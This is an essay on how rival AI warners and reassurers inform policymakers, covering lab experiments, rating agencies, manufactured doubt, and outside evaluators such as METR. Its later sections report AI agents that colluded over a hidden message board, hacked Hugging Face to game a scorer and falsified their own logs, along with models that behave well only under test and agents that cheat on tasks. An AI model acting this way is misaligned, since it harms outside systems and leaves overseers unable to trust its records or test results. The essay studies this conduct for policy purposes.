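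The experimenters then added rules that penalized lying or made it easier to detect. The table shows how much more likely listeners were to answer correctly than students who worked alone.

| Rule added to the contest between two opposed experts | Increase in the chance of a correct answer, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 14 (not clearly different from zero) |
| A 50% chance that the experimenter corrects false statements | 23 |
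| The experts exchange reasons | 44 |
| A 50% chance of correction, with a $1 fine for a lie if it happens | 46 |
| A certain $1 fine for each lie | 51 |
| A certain $15 fine for each lie | 56 |
| Certain correction and a $2 fine for each lie | 60 |

A $1 fine helped listeners almost as much as a $15 fine, even though an expert could earn up to $5.50 by misleading 11 listeners, so the smaller fine didn't always make lying unprofitable. A modest but certain penalty for false statements about AI tests might therefore help listeners more than a rival who can contradict them. The comparison is imperfect because a company valued at a trillion dollars has far more to gain from a lie than a student with $5.50 at stake.

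Exchanging reasons let listeners follow the experts' arguments and check which was sound, but it didn't make the experts more honest. The expert who gained from wrong answers lied every time, so listeners always heard two conflicting answers. In *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), exchanging reasons closed the gap between listeners who were good at maths and those who weren't, which competition alone had not done. It didn't close the gap between easy and hard problems. Whether a future model will escape human control is much harder to work out than a school maths problem, so a legislator who listens to a debate about it should expect less help from the experts' reasons.

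The rule of trusting opponents when they agree carries over better from the laboratory. OpenAI and its critics agree that its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and they argue mainly about who is to blame and what follows. A legislator can safely start from that fact. The rule is riskier when opponents agree because they rely on the same flawed test. That problem didn't arise in the laboratory, where both experts had seen the correct answer.

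### Exaggeration that grows with practice

A second opinion may add nothing when senders face no penalty for what they say. In *The limited value of a second opinion*, Minozzi and Woon (2019) varied the number of senders, the size of their biases and whether they were biased in the same direction. The senders spoke in turn and could say anything. Receivers did no better with two senders than with one, whether the two were allies or opponents. They still learned more than the theory predicted from either arrangement, apparently because senders exaggerated in a simple way and receivers allowed for it.

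Receivers have more trouble correcting for exaggeration when they don't know how biased each sender is. Suppose the right answer is 20 on a scale from −100 to 100. One sender reports 30, a small exaggeration, and the other reports −60. A receiver who can't tell which has exaggerated more may choose the midpoint, −15, which would be right only if both had exaggerated equally. Political scientists call the second sender's tactic *jamming*, sending a message to leave the audience unsure who has told the truth.

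In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) tested a contest between two senders who had private biases and spoke at the same time. The senders didn't jam as precisely as the theory predicted. They consistently exaggerated, though by less than would have earned them the most, and the exaggeration grew over the rounds until communication broke down.

A companion experiment, *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment* (Minozzi and Woon, 2012), suggests that people may become less honest as they keep competing with a rival sender. Some senders read that they were lobbyists, and others read that they were "Player A" or "Player B". The lobbyists exaggerated more at first, but by the end of 24 to 32 rounds both groups were exaggerating persistently. Minozzi and Woon conclude that competition crowds out people's aversion to lying.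 Every sender had a rival, however, so practice alone might have had the same effect. The finding is still a reason to worry that, in a long public argument over AI, researchers who began with careful estimates will start to exaggerate when they see their opponents' bolder claims get more attention.

Cheap talk did better in the experiment by Lai and colleagues, where two senders had different biases about two separate questions. But that success depended on a simple setting. When Vespa and Wilson (2016) tested the same idea with a harder problem, in which the receiver had to work out how to combine the senders' messages, the receiver usually learned only part of the truth.

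### Audiences that relax too soon

Competition can also make an audience less sceptical. In *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025) studied sellers who could withhold facts about a product but not forge them. Competing sellers disclosed more, as economists would expect. But buyers became less sceptical about what sellers had left out, which cancelled the benefit. Describing the same situation as competitive was enough to change buyers' behaviour. Penczynski and colleagues compare this to the Peltzman effect, named after an economist who argued that drivers take more risks when their cars are safer.

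Albertazzi and colleagues describe another disclosure experiment in which competition left receivers better off, because senders disclosed more and receivers remained about as sceptical as before. The benefit therefore seems to depend on whether the audience remains sceptical. A legislator who hears a company and a critic debate an AI model may feel that she has heard everything, even if neither has mentioned a test that both would prefer not to discuss.

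The danger is greater when sellers can lie. In *Trust Me* (Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter, 2022), senders and receivers felt psychological discomfort about lying and deceiving. This discomfort made the players better off overall, but adding competition did not, because competing senders lied a great deal and receivers failed to notice. The senders were competing to sell their own products, so they were more like AI developers praising their own models than like a developer and a critic arguing about the same model. *Communication in context*, a study of promises by Casella, Kartik and colleagues, found that competition can also change the commonly understood meaning of a message. If every developer calls its model "safe", people may come to take the word to mean only that the developer wants to sell the model.

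An honest public source can weaken disclosure too. In *When Public Signals Backfire*, Chen and Jin (2026) gave receivers a public signal related to a sender's private information. When the signal was more favourable, senders disclosed less and receivers interpreted their silence more generously. Receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without the public signal. Suppose a government institute gives an AI model a fairly good score after a quick test. People who hear nothing from the developer will assume that the model is fairly good, so a developer with a mediocre private result gains by staying quiet.

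The loss was greatest when the public signal was moderately accurate. A useless signal doesn't change anyone's mind, and an excellent one makes the sender's disclosure unnecessary. Many current safety tests probably fall between the two.

### Analysts, ratings, newspapers and auditors

Students in experiments play for small sums and for an hour or two. Economists have also studied several groups of professional senders, who have careers to protect.

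Stock analysts tend to predict higher profits than companies go on to earn, partly because the analysts' employers want business from those companies. In 2010 Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk published a study of companies that lost an analyst because two brokerage houses merged. Merging houses often have two people covering the same company and dismiss one. The merger has little to do with that company's prospects, so it comes close to an experiment. Over the next year, the remaining analysts made more optimistic forecasts for these companies than analysts made for similar ones. The effect was much stronger for companies that few analysts had covered before the merger.

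Competition could reduce bias without the analysts taking opposing sides. Most leaned towards optimism, but one who resisted could embarrass the others when the company announced its earnings. This is encouraging for AI, where only a few organisations evaluate the most capable models, so one more might matter a good deal. The analogy works well for forecasts that can be checked within months, but poorly for forecasts of catastrophe.

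In credit ratings, by contrast, competition seems to have increased bias. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate the bonds, and for many years Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn reported in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to bond yields and worse at predicting defaults.

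Competition can have this effect even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency independently assesses a risky bond and overrates it 20% of the time. A company with access to only one agency gets an inflated rating 20% of the time. If it can see three assessments and buy the most favourable, it gets an inflated rating 49% of the time. The pressure on agencies to please customers adds to this.

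Economists still disagree about how much damage Fitch did. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang argued in 2015 that Fitch had grown in industries that differed in other ways. Once they controlled for those differences, they found no link between Fitch's share and higher ratings. Han Xia's 2014 study supports the idea that it matters who pays a rating agency. It found that Standard & Poor's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, a small agency that charged investors instead of bond issuers, began to cover that company.

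More newspapers don't necessarily produce better news. Julia Cagé studied French local newspapers from 1944 to 2014 and found that when a new paper entered a market, the papers there employed fewer journalists and published less hard news, and turnout in local elections fell. An investigation costs the same however many people read it, so papers that split the same readers can each afford fewer investigations. The effect was strongest where readers were similar and the papers competed most directly. In the United States, Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson found that one more newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, but most of this effect came from a market's first paper rather than from added competitors.

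The clearest success came from removing the senders' need to compete for customers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, but could choose which ones. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

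Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing more honest auditors. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of the source of payment from that of the repeated measurements.

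### Payment, feedback and a common audience

These markets differ in who pays the sender and how soon the audience learns the truth. The table compares them and suggests the nearest equivalent among AI warners.

| Senders | Who pays | When the audience can check | Nearest case in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock analysts | Brokerage houses, some of which want the companies' business | When companies report their earnings | Forecasts of what models will be able to do within months |
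| Credit rating agencies | Mostly the companies they rate | After a default, perhaps years later | Evaluators whom developers choose and pay |
| French local newspapers | Readers and advertisers | Often never | Small watchdog groups that share the same few donors |
| Gujarat's auditors | The plants at first, then a central fund | When another inspector repeats the measurement | Inspectors whom a regulator assigns |

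Competition helps when senders compete to be right, but it does harm when they compete to please the people they judge. The analysts' case shows that it can help even when the payer has mixed motives, as long as errors soon become visible. This check was weaker for rating agencies, because a company with an inflated rating may take years to default or may never default. In Gujarat, the repeated measurements gave auditors prompt feedback that they would not otherwise have had.

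Feedback on catastrophic AI risk is slower still. Suppose one warner puts the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and a policymaker initially thinks each is equally likely to be right. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, she should still give the first warner a 48% chance of being right. In that time, an investor would have seen 40 quarterly earnings reports from a single company. If the catastrophe does happen, the first warner's chance of being right rises to 91%, but too late for the policymaker to prevent it.

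Forecasts over shorter periods help only if they are definite. If the botnet attack that Dario Amodei feared hasn't happened by September 2027, he could reasonably answer that he had said only that it "could" happen, and that companies had taken precautions because of the warning. An analyst who wrongly predicts earnings of $2 a share can't defend the forecast in either of these ways.

Competition also reduces bias only if the audience hears more than one side. Investors can compare all the forecasts for a company on one screen. In 2005 Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer modelled newspaper readers who enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. In their model, competing newspapers divide the readers between them and slant the news towards each group's beliefs. Only a conscientious reader who buys several newspapers benefits from the competition, because she can compare their slants.

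### Manufactured doubt

Industries facing regulation have long understood that it is enough to keep an argument going. In January 1954 American cigarette makers published a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to support research into smoking and health. "Doubt is our product," an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo explaining the strategy.

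Some of that doubt reached the scientific literature. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. A reader who counted articles without checking their authors would have found 39 on one side and 67 on the other, and might have thought the question fairly open.

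A company may also tell different audiences different things. In 2017, Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes compared ExxonMobil's documents on climate change. Among those that took a position, about 80% of the company's scientific papers and internal documents accepted that people were causing climate change. Only 12% of its editorial-style newspaper advertisements did so, while 81% expressed doubt. Jacob Coxon made a milder charge when he wrote that AI executives soften their language for the press, but he had no such count to support it.

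Yann Bramoullé and Caroline Orset modelled the industry's side of this contest in *Manufacturing Doubt* (2018). In their model, citizens wrongly treat the industry's claims as equal in reliability to scientific findings, and the government does what citizens think best. The industry spends more on reassuring citizens as scientists become more convinced that its product is harmful, then abruptly stops once their confidence is high enough.

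A simplified example shows why. Suppose the government will regulate if citizens put the chance of harm at 50% or more. Avoiding regulation is worth $10 million to the industry, and lowering citizens' estimate by one percentage point costs $400,000. If scientists put the chance at 40%, the industry needn't spend anything. At 60% it spends a little over $4 million, and at 70% a little over $8 million. At 80% it would have to spend more than $12 million, which is more than avoiding regulation is worth, so it spends nothing. The industry therefore spends the most when scientists are fairly sure of harm, but not so sure that swaying citizens would cost more than regulation.

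James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner showed in a series of models that an industry can mislead people using only genuine studies, by choosing which results to publicise. Suppose a product is harmful, but 30% of small studies suggest by chance that it's safe. Independent scientists publish ten studies, of which seven suggest harm and three suggest safety. The industry pays for another 20 and publicises only the six that suggest safety. The public now sees nine studies that suggest safety and seven that suggest harm.

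*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) studied this sort of choice in the laboratory, with a single sender who picked verifiable evidence from a larger pool. The results confirmed the theory's main predictions and suggested that selection, as well as concealment, is an important source of distortion. A rule that every company must publish something about its models would do little to prevent distortion from selection if the company could choose what to publish.

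The parallel with AI is imperfect. Tobacco and oil companies denied dangers that their own scientists had accepted, whereas the heads of several AI companies announce dangers that many outsiders doubt. The investors and political groups that oppose AI regulation are more like the tobacco and oil companies, since they gain from delay whether or not they are right. But scientists had evidence from smokers' bodies and decades of temperature records. Nobody has comparable evidence about human extinction from AI, so calling sceptics merchants of doubt assumes what the warners still have to show. A group inclined towards alarm could also use the same method by publicising only the tests in which models misbehave.

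### What people hear, and how much they can take in

Journalists can help a dubious campaign by giving both sides equal space. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined climate coverage in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Fifty-three percent of the articles they sampled gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to warming and the view that natural causes explained it, although few climate scientists held the second view.

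Balanced coverage can make experts seem more divided even when readers see exact figures. In experiments that Derek Koehler published in 2016, participants saw how many experts on a panel had taken each position. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side perceived less agreement among the experts than those who saw only the numbers. Balanced coverage of AI is sometimes accurate, because experts disagree widely about the risk of extinction, but it is misleading on narrower points, such as whether AI agents have ever escaped a test environment.

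Hearing two experts may also make people distrust both. Mock jurors who read a trial transcript with an expert for each side became sceptical of all expert testimony but no better at noticing flaws in the original expert's methods. If an audience will do nothing unless it is convinced of the danger, senders who lean toward reassurance can get the outcome they want by discrediting experts in general, including their own.

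Many people never hear the other side. In 2020 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, to watch its rival CNN for a month. The viewers learned things that Fox had covered less and changed some of their opinions, but most went back to Fox when the payments ended. They could have watched CNN before the study, so having a rival channel available had not been enough to inform them. Similarly, a convincing reply to an AI warning has little effect on people who follow only the warner.

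Even a willing audience has limited time. Boudreau and McCubbins report a related experiment in which 97% of participants chose to receive information from others when listening was free, 50% when it had a small cost, and only 4% when the cost was larger. A sender can therefore gain in practice by putting out so much material that the audience may not reach a rival's evidence, instead of answering that evidence. The persuasion theorems rule out this tactic by assumption.

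Suppose a legislator has time to read three of the 12 reports on her desk, and only one contains the decisive test. If she picks at random, she has a 25% chance of reading it. If a lobby group adds 48 reports that say nothing new, her chance falls to 5%, even if everything in them is true. In 2017, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that the Chinese government used a similar approach online. They estimated that it fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year, mostly to change the subject rather than argue with critics. A trusted adviser who read all 60 reports could undo much of the lobby group's effect by giving the legislator the decisive one.

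### Rival messages about AI risk

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about one AI danger make people worry less about another. In three online experiments, a total of 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but they remained just as worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more.

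This is the best direct evidence against the charge that talk of extinction distracts the public. It doesn't settle the matter, because the participants didn't have to choose what to read, while an editor has to choose what goes on the front page. Legislators also have limited time, and may drop a bill on surveillance to work on one about superintelligence even if they still care about both. Hoes and Gilardi showed each participant only one kind of headline, so the experiments show what each message does on its own, not what happens when a warner and a reassurer answer each other.

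In research on political subjects other than AI, Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2007 that when people hear two equally strong arguments together, the arguments tend to cancel out, and people fall back on their own values. In later experiments, they presented the arguments days or weeks apart. Many participants then gave most weight to the argument they had heard last, because the effect of the first had faded. If people respond to AI warnings in the same way, the side that speaks just before a vote has an advantage unrelated to its evidence. A legislature could reduce that advantage by hearing both sides on the same day.

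## Which claims rivals can check: alarms, reassurances and access to developers' evidence

When two warners contradict each other, the audience learns little unless at least one of them can test what the other claims. Alarms and reassurances about AI differ in how easily rivals can test them. One bad result can refute a company's claim that its model is safe, but the company usually decides who gets to look for one. Anyone can examine a campaigner's prediction of catastrophe, but it may be too vague to test. Since 2025 several developers have let outsiders check some of their claims, which has produced a small record of findings.

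### Why one failure outweighs many passes

Suppose a test catches half of all dangerous models and never flags a safe one. If a model fails, the policymaker knows it is dangerous, whatever she believed before. She learns much less if it passes. If she initially put the probability of danger at 0.2, dangerous models that pass make up 0.1 of all cases and safe models 0.8, so her estimate falls only to 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

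More tests help only if they can catch dangerous models that earlier tests missed. Some might escape every available test, for instance by recognising tests and behaving well during them. The table shows how likely she thinks danger is after a run of clean results. In the middle column, each test independently catches half of the dangerous models. In the right-hand column, a fifth of dangerous models escape every test, and each test independently catches five eighths of the rest, so it still catches half of all dangerous models.

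| Clean results | No model escapes every test | A fifth of dangerous models do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 4.8% |

If some dangerous models escape every test, her belief that a model is dangerous never falls below 0.04/0.84, or about 4.8%. If she considers a missed danger 24 times as bad as a needless restriction, she acts at 4% or above, so she will act no matter how many clean results she sees. A sender who wants to reassure her would need a new kind of test that catches some of the dangerous models the old ones miss.

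Rare misbehaviour is also hard to rule out. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves less than once in 1,000 tasks, a tester has to watch it complete about 3,000 tasks without an incident. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester has to watch about three million. A critic can show that the model sometimes misbehaves with a single incident.

Real tests flag some safe models, which weakens the critic's advantage. If the test above also flagged 5% of safe models, a failure would raise the policymaker's belief that the model is dangerous to 71% instead of 100%, which is still enough for her to act.

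### Alarms without a date

An alarm about what a model can do today is fairly easy to check, because someone can ask the model to do it. An alarm about the future needs a date and a threshold to be checkable. Suppose a warner says that if current methods are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that AI agents will cause a billion dollars of damage in a single attack by the end of 2028, and no chance if they are not. If 2028 ends without such an attack, the policymaker's belief in danger should fall from 0.2 to 0.09, slightly more than it would after a clean result from the first test.

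If the warner says only that AI will one day escape human control, a year without incident doesn't count against the claim. The claim may still be true, but opponents can attack only the reasoning behind it or the warner's motives, which may be why so much of the autumn's dispute was about motives.

Reassurances can be just as vague. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. An outsider could check this only if the company stated beforehand which findings would convince it. Anthropic has moved away from such statements. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough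 assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

A published threshold can't settle a dispute if nobody can measure well whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for models that can automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. This is hard to judge partly because models now do so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests that the scores no longer show how capable a model is, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

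### A low-risk rating with weak support

In the same risk report, Anthropic claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, a risk the previous report had called "very low". The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) numbers the claims in the argument, so a critic can dispute them one at a time. They include claims about what the models can do, such as that they probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and about what they are inclined to do, such as that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely.

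Rivals can test claims about what a model is able to do by trying hard to get the model to do it, although the model might hide its abilities. Claims about what a model is inclined to do are harder to test, because a model that behaves well in every situation a tester thinks of may behave badly in another.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but they did not accept much of Anthropic's argument for that rating. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

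Their doubt about the methods makes the rating weaker evidence. If Anthropic's methods produced a "low" rating in every low-risk case and in 70% of high-risk ones, a policymaker who had put the chance of high risk at 20% would lower it only to about 15% after seeing that rating. A reassurance based on a model's limited capabilities also has to be renewed for each stronger model.

METR had raised related problems before. Its first such check, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's agreement with that claim also rested partly on what the models couldn't do. In March 2026 METR (2026) warned that a later model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment. If so, some dangerous models may belong to the fifth that escape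 every test. In May METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise another public report in line with METR's review, so these checks can also change what the public reads.

The October review was light. Judging by their description of its scope, Jurkovic and her colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Even so, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

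### Six days inside OpenAI

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, almost all the evidence was on OpenAI's systems. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. On 26 August they published 91 pages of analysis and OpenAI published a 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

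Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found one another and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, so they looked for ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked and less to steal the answers.

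Each side of the public argument could find support in these results. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, though in the cases the investigators saw, they were trying to fool the scorer and not people. Someone inclined to raise the alarm might have publicised only the attack, while someone inclined to reassure might have mentioned only the motive for the falsification.

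The theory of verifiable disclosure assumes that nobody can forge evidence, but about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. Although OpenAI had handed over accurate copies, the agents had already altered the originals. Future inspectors who rely on transcripts may therefore need another record that the models can't access.

The outsiders did not contradict OpenAI's basic account, and they added a great deal to it. But they did not examine OpenAI's earlier training incidents, its planned remedies, or the later break-in to its infrastructure, and they did not see its report before publication. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI, so its approval gives the public weaker evidence than an independent investigation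 would.

Preparing for an inspection can also uncover evidence. In July Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained access to outsiders' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff found a batch that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that they then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

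There was a separate dispute over what these incidents meant. A faulty set-up had connected Claude to the internet after testers told it that it was in a simulation. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this explanation, according to the list that Mowshowitz reproduces, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

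### Deeper access and heavier redaction

METR's fullest investigation of Anthropic produced the report with the most evidence left out. METR was assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research, and Anthropic shared extensive private data. Anthropic then removed from the report most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The table compares the terms of this assessment with those of the two earlier investigations.

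| | Hugging Face attack (August) | Misalignment review (October) | AI research assessment (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsiders saw | Over 1,000 unredacted transcripts, and staff who answered questions | Anthropic's internal risk report | The private risk report and extensive other data |
| The company's power over publication | Could remove non-public information | Could veto the review or remove any part | Could remove non-public information |
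| What it removed | Nothing important, except where the text says so | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say that they depended on missing evidence. A reader can't infer much from the gaps. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster, which it would want to hide whether it was alarming or reassuring. That weakens the case, based on Grossman and Milgrom's argument, for treating the gaps as bad news.

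Anthropic's reason has some force, because full publication could provoke the kind of racing that Ding describes. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't examine it.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this holds back the whole field. She took part in the Hugging Face investigation and supports a role for outside evaluators, but says the science of auditing is less developed than talk about it suggests. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. If evaluators publish verdicts without evidence, other researchers can't work out which methods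 to trust.

### Tests that need less help from the developer

Alarms about present abilities have been easier to verify. One example is Anthropic's April announcement about the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Altman called marketing. Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws the model had found because their owners hadn't fixed them yet. It published cryptographic fingerprints for some of these flaws. The fingerprints would let it prove later that it had known about them in April.

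The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of the model. It reported that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges and was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. These results were consistent with the central claim of a large advance in hacking ability, but the simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-protected systems.

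Outside testing gave less support to the suggestion that only a model like Mythos could find such flaws. The security company AISLE gave eight other models, including small ones that anyone can download, the section of code containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight spotted it. But AISLE had already selected the right section, and finding it among millions of lines is much of the work. The test is therefore better evidence that small models can help attackers than that they match Mythos.

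Competing developers have checked each other only on limited terms. In an exercise published in August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed. Neither could examine the other's training or unreleased models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than Claude did, but that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models overall. OpenAI found that Claude often refused to answer factual questions when it was unsure, up to 70% of the time in some tests, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

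Both companies' general claims to take safety seriously were too vague for the results to disprove. The results did let customers compare the companies' models, and Anthropic's praise of o3 is credible because Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise a rival's model.

In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These results would refute a claim by any of these developers that its agents never cheat. Google's two models also differ more from each other than the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do, so a developer's reputation is a poor guide to how a particular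 model behaves.

Tests like these need roughly the access a paying customer has, so a developer can't easily stop them. But the results cover finished products in 25 situations, and provide little evidence about training or about models the developer uses only internally. Gray Swan, as a security company, also gains when buyers worry about security. Repeated tests by someone without that interest would show whether Gray Swan had chosen unusually tempting scenarios.

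### Working inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside tester who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to using embedded evaluators in Amodei's September essay. On 15 October, the company reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. It was also using SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face.

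Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within predefined categories, but it decides which information falls into them.

In his second essay, Amodei proposes that American law require embedded evaluators. He also wants the law to include risk assessments, testing and audits, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei adds that states should be free to go further in most areas and that compliance shouldn't shield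 companies from lawsuits.

A leaked draft bill had given a different impression of what Anthropic wanted. Calvin complained that the draft would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz welcomes the position in the essay but thinks the standards Anthropic hopes others will copy are still woefully inadequate. The leak let the public compare what the company said in private with what it said in public, a comparison that no evaluator of its models would have made possible.

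Other companies have made a weaker promise. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic also signed, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Amodei presents the accord as support for similar steps across the industry, but the pledge doesn't specify what these partners may see or publish. They could be a team working inside the company or a consultant who reads a finished report.

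Embedded evaluators bring the field closer to meeting the matching condition, but don't fully meet it. The condition requires that each sender alone could supply whatever all of them could supply together. A METR employee who finds an alarming result in Anthropic's files can report that it exists, even if the company would have left it out. But she can't publish everything that Anthropic could, and a critic such as Fight for the Future can't test an unreleased model.

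The evaluator instead offers a reason to trust the company's reports, as the auditors in Gujarat did once the plants no longer chose or paid them. Anthropic, however, chose METR itself. It aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators, which would at least address this difference from Gujarat.

### Can a guest be an inspector?

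Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR lacks the legal authority of a bank supervisor, so Anthropic could ask it to leave. METR had about 35 employees, few of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which could be worth millions of dollars.

Gyges also traces METR's funding. METR recently received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The money came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research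 centre with some of them.

METR's published work is the best reply. METR called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate in a review that Anthropic could have vetoed but let METR publish without redactions. METR's connections may also bias it in the other direction, because many of them worry about AI catastrophe. Some of the posts that Johnston collected accused METR of this bias. Opposite accusations make it harder to assume that an evaluator always favours the company, though they don't prove that it is neutral.

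Depending on a developer for access weakens an evaluator's reassurances more than its alarms. Suppose a policymaker thinks a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and an evaluator catches 80% of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. If the evaluator reports everything it finds, a clean report lowers that chance to about 5%. If it keeps quiet about half of what it finds for fear of losing access, a clean report lowers the chance only to 13%. An alarm is equally strong evidence of danger in both cases. The policymaker should therefore discount METR's agreement that risk is low more than its criticism.

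Anthropic can end the arrangement, but expelling the evaluator would make news, and policymakers would probably take it as a bad sign. Gradual pressure is harder to see, because an evaluator might soften a finding or postpone an awkward question without anyone outside knowing. METR's record also comes from a period when it judged the risk to be low. An unfavourable finding that threatened a major release would be a harder test of the relationship.

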